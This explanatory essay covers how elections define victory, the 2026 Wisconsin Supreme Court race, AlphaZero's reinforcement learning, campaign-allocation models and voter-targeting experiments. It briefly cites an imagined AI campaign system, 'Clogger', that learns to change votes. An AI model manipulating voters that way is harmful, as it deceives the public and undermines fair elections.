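# Election campaigns as contests with a clear win condition, and what AI could gain in them

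## What an election fixes in advance

An election campaign is an organised effort to win votes for a candidate, a party or a proposal before a set polling day. Campaigns raise money, buy advertising, send people to knock on doors and try to work out which of these efforts move voters. They can now hand part of that work to language models, which are AI systems that write text and hold conversations. Elections are unusual in that the law defines winning before anyone starts trying to win, and this partly determines how much a campaign could gain from using these models.

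The Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026 is a convenient example. Before the first ballot, the following was settled:

- Voting would take place on 7 April 2026, the day of the state's spring election.
- Any US citizen aged 18 or over who had lived in an election district or ward for 28 consecutive days could vote there, under the statutes that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes.
- The candidates were two appellate judges, Chris Taylor and Maria Lazar.
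- Whoever received the greatest number of legal votes would win, and if candidates tied for first place, the winner would emerge from a drawing of lots. The Wisconsin Legislature had written both provisions into its election code long before, and Justia's *2025 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2025) has the same wording.
- The prize was one seat on the state's highest court, for a term running from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2036, according to Third Branch eNews' *Chris Taylor elected to Wisconsin Supreme Court*, an article in the court system's newsletter.

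The candidates were the last thing to be settled. Taylor entered the race in May 2025 and Lazar only in October, after the sitting justice announced that she would not run again, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Chris Taylor Wins Wisconsin Supreme Court Race, Grows Liberal Majority* (2026). Everything else the election fixed in advance was in place before either of them entered. FOX6 News' *County results provide insight on Chris Taylor's Wisconsin Supreme Court win* reports that Taylor won with 60% of the vote.

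A win condition is a rule that defines which outcomes count as victory and when the contest ends. It must be stated beforehand and accepted by both sides, and a third party must be able to check the result against it. Many political goals don't meet these requirements. For example, Taylor and Lazar held one debate, but no rule determined the winner, so each camp could claim victory.

The Wisconsin rule largely fixes in advance how the winner is determined. As long as there are names on the ballot, it yields a winner for every possible count, including ties. It is less mechanical than the rules of chess, though. Only "legal votes" count, and the statute directs officials to give effect to the will of the voters even when the paperwork falls short, so somebody has to judge which ballots qualify. In a 1981 case that the Wisconsin Legislature notes beneath the statute, a court used this discretion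 to set aside a vote on moving a county seat because 40 percent of registered voters had not received ballots, even though the outcome would probably have been the same.

No statute can guarantee that the losing side will accept the result. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, the losing side did accept it. The state's Republican chair responded to the defeat by asking his party to "stay united and continue fighting", which is how a side talks when it has moved on to the next race. *Democratic-backed Chris Taylor wins Wisconsin Supreme Court race, growing liberal majority* (WTOP News, 2026) quotes him and also reports that in 2020 the same court came within one vote of siding with Donald Trump's attempt to invalidate enough ballots to overturn his loss in the state.

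Outsiders could check the result twice. The Associated Press, a news agency with no stake in the seat, collected the county figures and named Taylor the winner at 8:36 that evening. The Wisconsin Elections Commission, which oversees voting in the state, does not compile unofficial results and pointed the public to the agency's tally of at least 1,506,442 votes. For the official check, according to *WEC spring election concludes with no major issues* (2026), each county had to convene a board of canvassers, generally the county clerk and two other people, by 9 a.m. on 13 April to begin certifying its figures. The state commission certified the results after the counties did.

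A win condition ends only the contest it defines. This election settled who would hold one seat, and *New Wisconsin Supreme Court Justice welcomed to the court* (Burton, 2026) reported that Taylor's investiture took place in Madison in August. The wider struggle over the court continues, with another open seat in 2027. According to Urban Milwaukee, conservatives would have to win that race and the next two to have a chance of retaking the majority in 2030.

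### Learning from a final score

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward (a signal of success or failure) and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, describes the aim as a strategy that maximises a long-term reward, such as winning the game, even if some moves look wrong for a while, like giving up a queen. Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections* imagines a campaign machine, Clogger, that would learn to change votes by the same method.

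The clearest demonstration is AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games to study and no advice on strategy. From the rules, the program could work out the position that would follow any sequence of moves, recognise when a game was over, and score it −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win.

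AlphaZero's core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. Given a position on the board, the network produces a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the final result, v. Before choosing a move the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, spending most of them on moves that look promising, and these yield a better-informed set of move probabilities, **π**. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, z. Then it changes the parameters so as to reduce the quantity

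l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network forecast the result badly. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** is large when the network's immediate guess about good moves differs from what the simulations favoured. The remaining term, with its constant c, keeps the parameters small to limit overfitting to the games the network has played. Training therefore uses one number, the result z at the end of the game, to score the network's forecast at every position.

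For chess, this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second, on 5,000 specialised chips used only to generate games. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. Chess, Go and shogi differ considerably in their tactics and in the number of possible positions, but all three have a complete set of rules and a scored ending, which is most of what the method requires.

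Each of the four tests helps explain why a machine can learn the game. The rule exists beforehand, so programmers can write it into the machine. Anyone can check it, so the machine can score its own games without a human judge. Every game produces a finished example because the rule ends it, and since neither player can reject the rule, the machine doesn't have to learn how to dispute the result. Reinforcement learning is not the only way to achieve strong play, since, as Barak and Edelman point out, recent versions of Stockfish do very well without it. But the builders of those versions had the same scored ending to test against.

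### Goal, feedback and simulator

The United States has held sixty presidential elections, from 1788–89 to 2024, while AlphaZero played that many games of chess in less than a twentieth of a second during training.

Even sixty overstates the number of elections a forecaster or strategist can use, because a campaign today can learn little from a race fought by telegraph and party newspaper. The models examined in *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) all draw on elections since the Second World War, so 2018 was only the 19th midterm in their data. The 2026 midterm is the 21st. Presidential elections are also rare, and *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) says in its abstract, reprinted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that society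 lacks the data to judge forecasts by their results. Forecasting is easier than campaigning, because a forecaster only has to predict the outcome and doesn't need to know what would change it.

There are many smaller races. The House of Representatives fills 435 seats every two years, and Wisconsin is partway through six straight years with a Supreme Court seat on the ballot. These races help, but less than their number implies, because conditions change from one to the next. In 2025, control of the Wisconsin court was at stake and spending passed $100 million, a national record for a judicial race. In 2026, control was not at stake, spending was less than $10 million, and about 863,000 fewer people voted, according to figures from FOX6 News.

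It is also hard to tell why Taylor won. She campaigned on abortion rights and started five months before Lazar. Turnout was low, and she spent about nine times as much as Lazar on television advertising, according to a Brennan Center tally cited by WTOP News. Any of these might have mattered a lot or hardly at all. Nobody can rerun the April 2026 election with equal advertising to see whether the result changes, the way a chess program can go back to move 20 and try something else.

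Chess combines three things that are easy to mistake for one: a clear goal, set by the rules; frequent feedback, with results arriving fast enough to learn from; and a simulator, a model exact enough that practice inside it is as good as the real thing. An election also has a clear goal. Its official feedback comes only once, at the end, as a total, and the secret ballot hides which voters the campaign won over. The rules of an election don't supply a simulator, because the election code specifies how officials count votes but not how 1.5 million people decide to cast them.

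Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses a similar checklist when he chooses scientific problems for AI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he looks for an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and either enough data to learn how that space is laid out or a simulator that can generate more. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he specifies that the simulator should be "accurate and efficient". A campaign has a clear objective and an enormous space of possible solutions, since it can choose which messages to send, to whom and on which days. It is less clear whether a campaign has enough data or a good enough simulator.

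A good enough body of data can stand in for a simulator. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had no simulator to practise with. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over several decades, which Hassabis calls "just about enough". Elections are harder to learn from because, unlike the way a protein folds, voters' opinions change from year to year, and the rival campaign reacts. Past elections are also few, so the practical question is whether a campaign can produce useful data of its own before polling day.

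### Finding out what works

The main tool for producing such data is the randomised experiment. A campaign randomly chooses who on a list receives a message, then compares those people with the rest. If the groups are large enough, random selection makes them alike in age, income, party and everything else, so any later difference too big to be luck must come from the message. If 52% of those who received a reminder voted and 50% of the others did, the reminder raised turnout by 2 percentage points (pp).

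These experiments take two main forms. In a survey experiment, recruited participants see a message and then report their views. This is quick and fairly cheap, but a survey answer is a proxy outcome, a measurable substitute for the vote the campaign wants. People may give one answer in August and vote another way in November, or not vote at all. A field experiment tests the message on real voters during a real campaign, which is closer to the goal but much slower.

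What a campaign can measure also depends on whether it is trying to persuade or mobilise. Persuasion means changing which candidate or position a person supports. Mobilisation means getting existing supporters to vote. In a two-candidate race, persuading one of the rival's voters to switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, while bringing out one more supporter changes it by one. But mobilisation is easier to verify. American campaigns work from a voter file, a list of registered voters built from public records, which shows who voted but not for whom. A campaign can therefore look up whether the people it contacted voted, but to find out whether it persuaded them, it has to ask them, and their answers may be unreliable.

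An AI system that learned from such experiments would be useful to a campaign only if it helped against opponents who were also trying to win and might have a similar system. A strategic advantage is an edge in planning and execution that raises a side's chance of beating capable opponents. Beating an absent or bankrupt rival is no evidence of a strategic advantage, and Taylor's margin of about 20 percentage points over an opponent with a fraction of her money would be weak evidence for any theory of clever campaigning.

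Governing is even harder to score. Taylor's ten years as a judge will end on a known date, but no count on that date will show whether she judged well, and the same is true of a governor or a president. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that nobody can assess the long-term strategies of company and national leaders with confidence until someone has carried them out.

They expect AI to be strongest at work that people can evaluate quickly. A campaign is harder to evaluate than a chess game but easier than a government. It lasts for months and yields one official result, but much of the work consists of small tasks, such as drafting a message or choosing whom to call, that somebody could test within days. If AI does come to give one political side a strategic advantage over another, would that advantage appear first in elections, where victory is clear?

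## How votes become victory and where campaigns spend effort

Wisconsin fills its court seats by plurality rule, so the candidate with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. Taylor won 60% and got the same ten-year term that a one-vote lead would have given her, so the extra votes only made her win more secure. The law determines who wins, but a campaign still has to decide what to maximise, and candidates sometimes want something other than the office.

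Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, knew from his party's polls that he was going to lose, but he said the conservative cause would be stronger if he could win as much as 45% of the vote. *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974) mentions him in a footnote on campaign goals, along with another scholar's suggestion that some of his inner circle cared more about controlling the Republican Party than about the presidency. For a candidate like Goldwater, a vote is worth having anywhere, even in a state he will lose by 20 points, but candidates who want the office should spend their effort quite differently.

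### What one more point is worth

A candidate who only wants to win should maximise the probability of finishing ahead. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that probability is

P(win) = Φ(expected lead / σ)

The expected lead is the candidate's forecast vote share minus the main rival's. σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty in that lead, which is roughly how far the result is likely to be from the forecast. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

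Suppose σ is 4 points. A candidate in a tied race has a 50% chance of winning, and gaining one point raises it to Φ(0.25), or about 60%. For a candidate eight points behind, the same gain raises the chance from Φ(−2), or about 2%, to about 4%. The point adds about ten percentage points to the chance of winning in the tied race and less than two in the other, although a consultant could truthfully claim to have raised the trailing candidate's chances by about three-quarters.

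A σ of 4 is rather low for early in a campaign. In the preliminary draft *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation*, the economist David Strömberg (2001) forecast presidential results in each state from early September polls and other data, and reports an average error of 3.0 points in a candidate's vote share. In a two-candidate race, a 3-point miss in the share is a 6-point miss in the lead, which implies a σ of about 7.5. With that σ, an extra point raises a tied candidate's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, and raises the chance of a candidate eight points behind from about 14% to 18%. An extra point still helps more in a close race, but the difference is smaller than in the final week, when the polls have had longer to settle.

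In a state where five million people vote, a one-point lead is 50,000 votes. A campaign could gain that point by persuading 25,000 of its rival's supporters to switch sides, since each switch moves the margin by two votes, or by turning out about 50,000 of its own supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

Chess has a similar-looking formula. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts the score between two players from the gap d between their ratings:

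expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point Elo gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, with a draw counting as half a win. With σ at 4, a lead of a little over five points gives a candidate about a 91% chance of winning. AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish, which corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo points.

But the two numbers measure different things. Chess players start every game from nearly equal positions and play many games, so a rating gap is good evidence of a difference in skill. A candidate may have a 98% chance of winning because her state has voted for her party for thirty years, and even a brilliant campaign against her will probably lose. More skilled campaigning therefore changes who wins only where the race is already close.

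### Counting seats or counting majorities

A party contesting a legislature fights many of these races at once, so "winning" can mean two things even to people who care only about power. The party could maximise its expected number of seats, which is the sum of its chances of winning each district, or its probability of holding a majority, which usually decides which bills pass. *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* (Snyder, 1989) compares these goals in a model of two-party competition and finds that they can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

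Suppose a party is certain of all but one of the seats it needs for a majority, and two districts, North and South, are undecided. The party is tied in North and four points ahead in South, and the two results are independent. With σ at 4, it has a 50% chance of winning North and an 84% chance of winning South.

An extra point adds about 0.10 expected seats in North and 0.05 in South, so a party that wants the most seats on average should campaign in North. If it wants a majority, it should campaign in South, where it is already ahead. It misses the majority only if it loses both districts, which has a probability of about 7.9%. An extra point in South reduces that to 5.3%, compared with 6.4% for an extra point in North. South matters more because the party needs it whenever it loses North, which happens half the time, whereas it needs North only when it loses South, which happens 16% of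 the time.

The rival needs both seats, so by the same arithmetic it also spends in South. Parties spend more in the safe districts of the side with the advantage than in those of the weaker side, a pattern that Strömberg's draft attributes to Snyder. This would look like a mistake to an observer who assumed that both parties wanted as many seats as possible. A party's goal also affects how it would draw district boundaries, as Owen and Grofman discuss in *Optimal partisan gerrymandering*.

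A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win an American presidential election. Each state has as many electoral votes as it has members of Congress, and Washington, D.C. has three. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electoral votes to whoever gets the most popular votes there, and those two award some of theirs by congressional district. If the count is 269 to 269, the House of Representatives chooses the president.

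A presidential candidate wins by reaching 270 electoral votes, and maximizing the chance of that is a different goal from maximizing the national vote or the average number of electoral votes. In *The Electoral College*, a guide for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, Strömberg (2024) counts five elections out of the 59 up to 2020 in which the winner of the Electoral College lost the popular vote. In 2016, Donald Trump got no electoral votes for his 346,000 votes in New Hampshire, which he lost by 0.4% of the vote, and Hillary Clinton got none for her 2.3 million votes in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2%.

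### Blotto and the 3/2's rule

The oldest model of this kind of contest is a puzzle, now called Colonel Blotto, that the French mathematician Émile Borel posed in 1921. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

The same game can be played with campaign days instead of troops. Each candidate has six days to divide among three equally valuable states, and needs to win two of them. Spending two days in each state loses to a rival who skips the first and spends three days in each of the others. That plan loses in turn to two days, none and four. A rival who knows a candidate's plan can always beat it by skipping the state where she spends the most days and spending one more day than she does in each of the other two. The solution is to be unpredictable by choosing a plan at random,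 with carefully chosen probabilities. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

*The Swing Ratio and Game Theory* (Sankoff and Mellos, 1972) uses a game of this type to study legislative seats. Two parties with unequal resources compete for many seats, and each party's share of resources represents its share of the vote. The model predicts that a party that gains one percentage point of the vote gains about two percentage points of the seats.

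In the Colonel Blotto game, a candidate who outspends her rival by a dollar in a state is certain to win it, which is unrealistic. Valles and Beaglehole (2024), in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto*, attribute the game's small practical influence to this all-or-nothing reward and a lack of fast algorithms. They apply a faster algorithm to a more general version of the game and argue that the game can now help with real budgets. A computer can explore such a game thoroughly, much as AlphaZero explored chess, but the plans it finds are only as good as the assumed link between spending and votes.

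Brams and Davis modelled outcomes as probabilistic rather than certain. They assumed two candidates with equal resources, each trying to maximise expected electoral votes, and concluded that both should spend in proportion to each state's electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. A state with four times as many electoral votes as another would get eight times the money.

As a rough sketch of the reasoning, let v be a state's electoral votes, n its number of undecided voters, and r what each candidate spends there.

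1. When both candidates spend the same amount, each undecided voter is equally likely to go either way.
2. If one candidate spends slightly more, each voter's chance of choosing her rises a little above one half. The rise is proportional to the extra spending divided by r, so a dollar does less where both sides have already spent heavily.
3. With many voters deciding independently, luck averages out, and a slight tilt more reliably produces a win. This effect grows with √n.
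4. The prize is v electoral votes, so an extra dollar earns about v√n / r.
5. A sensible candidate moves money around until an extra dollar earns the same everywhere, which makes r proportional to v√n. Larger states have proportionally more undecided voters, so this comes to v × √v, or v^(3/2).

Under this rule, a voter in the largest states is up to three times as attractive a target as one in the smallest. Brams and Davis note that the rule withstands small departures by a rival but not every large one, so a candidate who follows it could lose to an opponent who, for example, gives up on some states.

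Brams and Davis found that the rule fitted candidates' travel in the four elections from 1960 to 1972 quite well. *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign* (Bartels, 1985) tested it on the internal records of Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign by estimating the exponent that relates spending to electoral votes. An exponent of 1 would mean spending in proportion to electoral votes, and 1.5 would match the rule. The estimates were 1.64 for campaign trips and 1.70 for advertising. Both are closer to 1.72 than to 1.5, and 1.72 roughly describes the best plan in a later model by Mark Lake, in which candidates maximise their probability of winning.

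The figure for state organisation money was only 1.20, and for staff 1.13. Bartels explains the gap by distinguishing "instrumental" effort, which is meant to win votes, from "ornamental" effort, which keeps supporters and journalists happy. Advertising can be ornamental too. Gerald Ford's advertising director admitted after the 1976 election that the campaign had given up on Black voters but bought a few spots on Black radio stations to keep the press from reporting that it had.

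The fit is less impressive after controlling for other differences between states. When Bartels controlled for each state's competitiveness, region, urban density and Carter's record there in the primaries, the exponent fell to 1.30 for trips and 1.45 for advertising. Step 3 also depends on voters deciding independently. If a scandal or a recession moves a million people in the same direction, those swings don't average out in large states any more than in small ones, and most of the argument for the extra √v disappears.

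The rule is least useful as a guide to present-day campaigns because it treats every state as a toss-up. It would give California, with 54 electoral votes, more of a candidate's time than all seven 2024 battleground states combined.

### The chance of being decisive

Strömberg's model deals with both problems. It lets voters move together, and it takes account of how each state is leaning. The published version, Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, assumes that candidates want to maximise the probability of winning the election. The 2001 draft sets out the steps:

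1. Each candidate has the same number of campaign days to divide among the states. A day in a state wins over some voters, and each further day there wins over fewer.
2. Between the planning stage and polling day, surprises move the vote. One national surprise shifts every state together, and each state has its own as well. The candidates know how large these surprises tend to be but not which way they will go.
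3. For any pair of plans, this gives each candidate a probability of carrying each state. Adding up the electoral votes gives an approximate probability of winning the presidency.
4. Each candidate picks the best plan given the other's. In equilibrium, they choose the same one.

What decides a state's share of the days is a quantity called Q. It measures roughly how likely it is that the state will be pivotal, meaning that its electoral votes decide who becomes president, and that its own vote will be close at the same time. If the returns to extra days diminish in a particular way (logarithmically), the answer is very simple:

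share of days in a state = Q for that state / sum of Q over all states

Strömberg checked what Q was measuring by simulating a million outcomes for each election from 1988 to 2000 and counting how often each state was both pivotal and within a point of an even split. The counts matched Q almost perfectly. Q is roughly proportional to a state's electoral votes, so it favors large states much less than the 3/2's rule does.

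If one party leads 60–40 nationally, the most valuable states in Strömberg's estimates would be those where that party leads by about 55–45, because they are likely to be close if the whole election becomes close. States where polls show a tie are less useful to the trailing candidate, because if they are still tied when the country votes 60–40, he has lost anyway.

Risk also affects where candidates should campaign. A candidate who is behind should want the electoral vote to be less predictable, while the favourite should want it to be more predictable. Both therefore have reason to put more effort into large states where the favourite is leading, for the same reason that both parties went to South in the example above.

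Using polls from mid-September 2000, the model ranked Florida as the state that deserved the most attention, followed by Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio. Florida decided the election by 537 votes. Eight of the model's top ten states were also in the campaigns' actual top ten, and the correlation between predicted and actual visits was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The published paper reports correlations of 0.9 for both 2000 and 2004.

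Much of that agreement comes from state size, since any plan that sends candidates to large states will correlate with what candidates do. Visits per electoral vote are a stricter test, and for these the draft reports a correlation of 0.81 for 2000, but only 0.58 for 1992, 0.25 for 1988 and 0.12 for 1996. Strömberg suggests that candidates in lopsided races may have concerns other than winning, and that it is harder to work out which states matter in those races. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean the evidence for the model comes mostly from close elections.

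Even the strongest of these correlations shows only that strategists respond to the incentives in the model, not that their visits won votes. It does suggest that experienced campaigners with ordinary polls were already choosing states about as well as an optimising model would, at least when the race was close. If so, better software would do little to improve the choice of states, and any large advantage would have to come from what a campaign does within them.

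A much cruder calculation also works fairly well. Mihaley (2025), in *Measuring the Strategic Value of States in the U.S. Electoral College*, multiplied each state's share of electoral votes by a measure of how close its previous presidential vote had been. Results from 2012 helped to predict visits in 2016, and results from 2016 did the same for 2020. Her measure gives a tied state a closeness score of 0.50 and a 60–40 state 0.40, although no campaign would bother with the second. The calculation still has predictive power, which suggests that size and closeness strongly influence where campaigns travel.

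### Where the candidates went

In 1976, California and New York received the most campaign visits, with 12% and 10% of the total, but by 2020 neither received any. Strömberg's 2024 guide finds that inequality in visits per voter more than doubled over that period, mainly because the states have drifted further apart politically and better polling lets campaigns recognise a safe state early. Winner-take-all rules make visiting a safe state worthless to a candidate. The extra electoral votes that small states get have almost no effect on the inequality.

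The favoured states also change. Ohio had 73 campaign events in 2012 and none in 2024, according to National Popular Vote, a group that wants the national vote to decide the presidency. *Presidential campaign events in 2024* (Otis, 2024) counts 261 events between the party conventions and election day. Seven states hosted 94% of them, and 32 states had none.

All seven states were competitive, so they test the 3/2's rule more fairly than the whole country does. The table divides a candidate's time among them by the rule and compares the result with both campaigns' visits from March 2024 onwards. The electoral votes come from National Popular Vote's *Almost All (93%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign Is Concentrated on 7 States* (2024), and the visits come from an Associated Press count in PBS's *Trump holds final campaign rally in Michigan before voting begins Tuesday* (2024).

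| State | Electoral votes | Share under the 3/2's rule | Actual visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 24% | 80 | 25% |
| North Carolina | 16 | 18% | 45 | 14% |
| Georgia | 16 | 18% | 26 | 8% |
| Michigan | 15 | 17% | 63 | 20% |
| Arizona | 11 | 10% | 27 | 9% |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 9% | 50 | 16% |
| Nevada | 6 | 4% | 25 | 8% |

The rule predicts the number of visits to Pennsylvania almost exactly but is far off for Georgia. Wisconsin received nearly twice as many visits as Georgia with far fewer electoral votes, so the campaigns were clearly weighing something besides size. Advertising followed the rule more closely, at least in the two most expensive states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the candidates and their allies had spent more than $538 million on advertising to reach Pennsylvania voters, about $185 million more than in Michigan. The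 ratio is roughly 1.5, compared with 1.4 under the rule and less than 1.3 if spending were proportional to electoral votes.

Forecasters now publish a measure similar to Strömberg's Q: the chance that a state will be the tipping point. If states are ranked by the winner's share of the vote, from highest to lowest, the tipping-point state is the one whose electoral votes bring the winner's running total to 270. In Joe Biden's 2020 victory, it was Wisconsin. Before the 2024 vote, Silver Bulletin's *A tour of the 7 key swing states* gave Kamala Harris a 63% chance of winning Michigan and put the chance that Michigan would be the tipping-point state at 14%. Silver Bulletin also estimated that anyone who knew the winner in each of the seven battlegrounds could name the next president about 99% of the time.

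Simulations that Strömberg cites suggest that a margin of a thousand votes or fewer is about 40 times more likely to decide a presidential election under the Electoral College than under a single national vote. Such a finish is still very unlikely in any given year. A campaign can plan for a lead of a point or two, but not for a margin that small.

In 2024, Trump carried all seven battleground states, but he won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each. If one voter in a hundred in those three states had switched from Trump to Harris, she would have won all three and the presidency. Their 44 electoral votes, plus 225 from safely Democratic states and the one she won in Nebraska's second congressional district, would have given her 270. Winning only two of the three would not have been enough, and two more points in California or Texas would not have gained her any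 electoral votes.

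## How campaigns measure what works

Once a campaign has chosen a state where voters could decide the election, it still has to find out what influences them. The American voter file records who voted but not for whom, so a campaign can check mobilisation directly but not persuasion.

After a turnout test on 100,000 supporters, the campaign can look up whether each one voted. It doesn't have to ask them, which avoids errors from people who exaggerate or misremember.

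A campaign can test an argument for its candidate by surveying people, but most of them won't answer. It can also send the argument to randomly selected precincts and compare their official vote totals with those of other precincts. This measures real votes, but there are far fewer precincts than voters to experiment on, and a better total could mean either that the campaign persuaded people or that more of its existing supporters turned out.

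Researchers have concentrated on outcomes for which records exist, such as turnout. Gerber and Green (2016) describe turnout experiments as the largest and most fully developed part of the field-experiment literature on political participation. Similarly, the review *Data campaigning* argues that data has helped campaigns much more with turnout and fundraising than with persuasion.

A serious drawback of turnout tests is that their results arrive after the election and can only help with the next one. Campaigns can get survey results within days and count donations and sign-ups within hours, but the outcomes they can measure fastest are the furthest from the vote.

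### Scoring the voters

Campaigns try to learn in a loop. They collect data on voters, use it to predict who is worth contacting, test a message on some of them, change the message or the contact list, and test again. The predictions take the form of scores attached to each name in the voter file. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe the main ones:

- A turnout score estimates the probability that a person will vote.
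- A support score runs from 0 to 100. Among people with a score of 70, about 70% should prefer the candidate.
- A persuadability score, which Nickerson and Rogers call a responsiveness score, predicts how much contact from the campaign will change what a person thinks or does.

Turnout is the easiest to predict because each person's past turnout is on record. Campaigns used to count how many of the last four general elections a person had voted in. A model that uses the whole record, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout between people than that count does.

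To produce support scores, a campaign asks a sample of voters whom they prefer, fits a statistical model that links their answers to traits such as age and party registration, and uses the model to score everyone else from 0 to 100. A voter who scores 50 may be undecided or may have strong views that the model can't predict. The scores identify supporters better than opponents because a campaign has records of its own donors and volunteers but not of its rival's. Typically, two to three times as many people score 99 or 100 as score 0 or 1.

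Persuadability is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same voter both with and without a phone call. The campaign has to run an experiment and then look for the groups on which the call had the most effect. If women responded more than men, the campaign can call more women, although it hasn't shown that gender was the reason. Some groups will also look responsive by chance. Any score can reflect such flukes, and Nickerson and Rogers give the example of an analyst who finds, with no plausible explanation, that people aged 37 to 43 lean Republican.

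A good persuadability score could be very valuable. Nickerson and Rogers imagine a state with 8.5 million voters, about as many as Florida had in 2012, where contacting 100 people gains the candidate two votes on average. The score sorts voters into fifths by how they respond to contact. For every 100 people contacted, the candidate gains six votes in the most responsive fifth, four in the next, two in the middle fifth and none in the fourth, and loses two in the last.

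| Share of voters contacted | Votes gained by contacting people at random | Votes gained by starting with the most persuadable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34,000 | 102,000 |
| 40% | 68,000 | 170,000 |
| 60% | 102,000 | 204,000 |
| 80% | 136,000 | 204,000 |
| 100% | 170,000 | 170,000 |

The score triples the return for a campaign that can reach only a fifth of the voters but doesn't change it for one that contacts everybody. However, Nickerson and Rogers made up these multipliers and call them fairly generous. A real campaign would have to estimate them from a very large experiment.

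There is better evidence that scores changed whom campaigns contacted. Nickerson and Rogers describe maps of contacts in Ohio by clients of Catalist, a company that supplies voter data to progressive groups. In 2004, the clients concentrated on likely Democrats regardless of their chance of voting, so they spent effort on some people who would almost certainly vote anyway and on others who almost certainly wouldn't. By 2008, they were concentrating on Democrats who might stay at home and on regular voters who might support either side. These were more sensible targets, although the maps can't show how many votes the change gained.

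### The price of one point

To compare two equal groups, one that receives a message and one that doesn't, a campaign needs roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who support the candidate, and d is the smallest change the campaign wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the message does nothing. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d.

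With voters split 50–50, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point change takes 25 times as many, about 39,200, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision needed.

A turnout test with 39,200 people in each group is affordable because the campaign only has to look up whether they voted. A persuasion test of the same size requires 78,400 completed interviews. If 9% of people respond to the survey, the campaign has to try to contact about 870,000 people.

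Nine percent was the response rate in a test that Barack Obama's re-election campaign ran in early 2012, at the time the largest field experiment that any political campaign had conducted on volunteer persuasion calls. Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, explains how it worked:

1. The campaign drew a sample of 750,000 registered voters with working landlines in 19 states.
2. It matched them into pairs on up to 13 traits, such as age, party and past voting, and randomly picked one of each pair to receive a call.
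3. Over about a month, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls.
4. Two to five days after each attempt, a survey firm that didn't know about the experiment phoned both members of a random selection of the pairs. It completed 18,554 interviews.

Among people with a preference, Obama's support was 2.1 points higher in the group assigned to receive calls. But the volunteers reached only 38% of that group's survey respondents. If the calls affected only the people who took them, the effect of a completed call was 2.1 divided by 0.38, or about 5 points.

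Missed calls also make the test much more expensive. They shrink the measurable difference to 38% of its full size, and because the formula squares that difference, the campaign needs about seven times as many interviews. To detect a 5-point effect of a conversation, it needs about 10,900 people in each group, close to what Obama's campaign had, instead of 1,570. Detecting a 1-point effect would have taken about 540,000 interviews and, at the same response rate, six million phone numbers.

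The 5-point estimate was still imprecise. Its standard error was 2.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. The campaign mainly wanted to model who was persuadable, which is harder than measuring the average effect. Detecting a difference between men and women takes about four times as many interviews as detecting an average effect of the same size.

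More interviews wouldn't fix every problem. The people who answered had an average age of 60, and 91% were white, so the campaign learned little about voters who don't pick up the phone. The calls could also have changed who was willing to answer the survey, which would make the two groups of respondents no longer comparable, however large they were. Nickerson checked and found that the groups looked alike, but in a 2008 experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters, persuasive visits made infrequent voters less likely to respond to the follow-up survey.

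### Sign-ups and donations

Tests on websites and in emails avoid these difficulties because the campaign can see how each person responds. In late 2007, Obama's first presidential campaign tested 24 combinations of a button and a picture or video on visitors to its website. Of the visitors who saw the best one, a family photograph with a button marked "Learn More", 11.6% signed up for emails, compared with 8.3% for the original page. Each combination was shown to about 13,000 visitors, when about 1,250 would have been enough to detect a gap that large between two pages.

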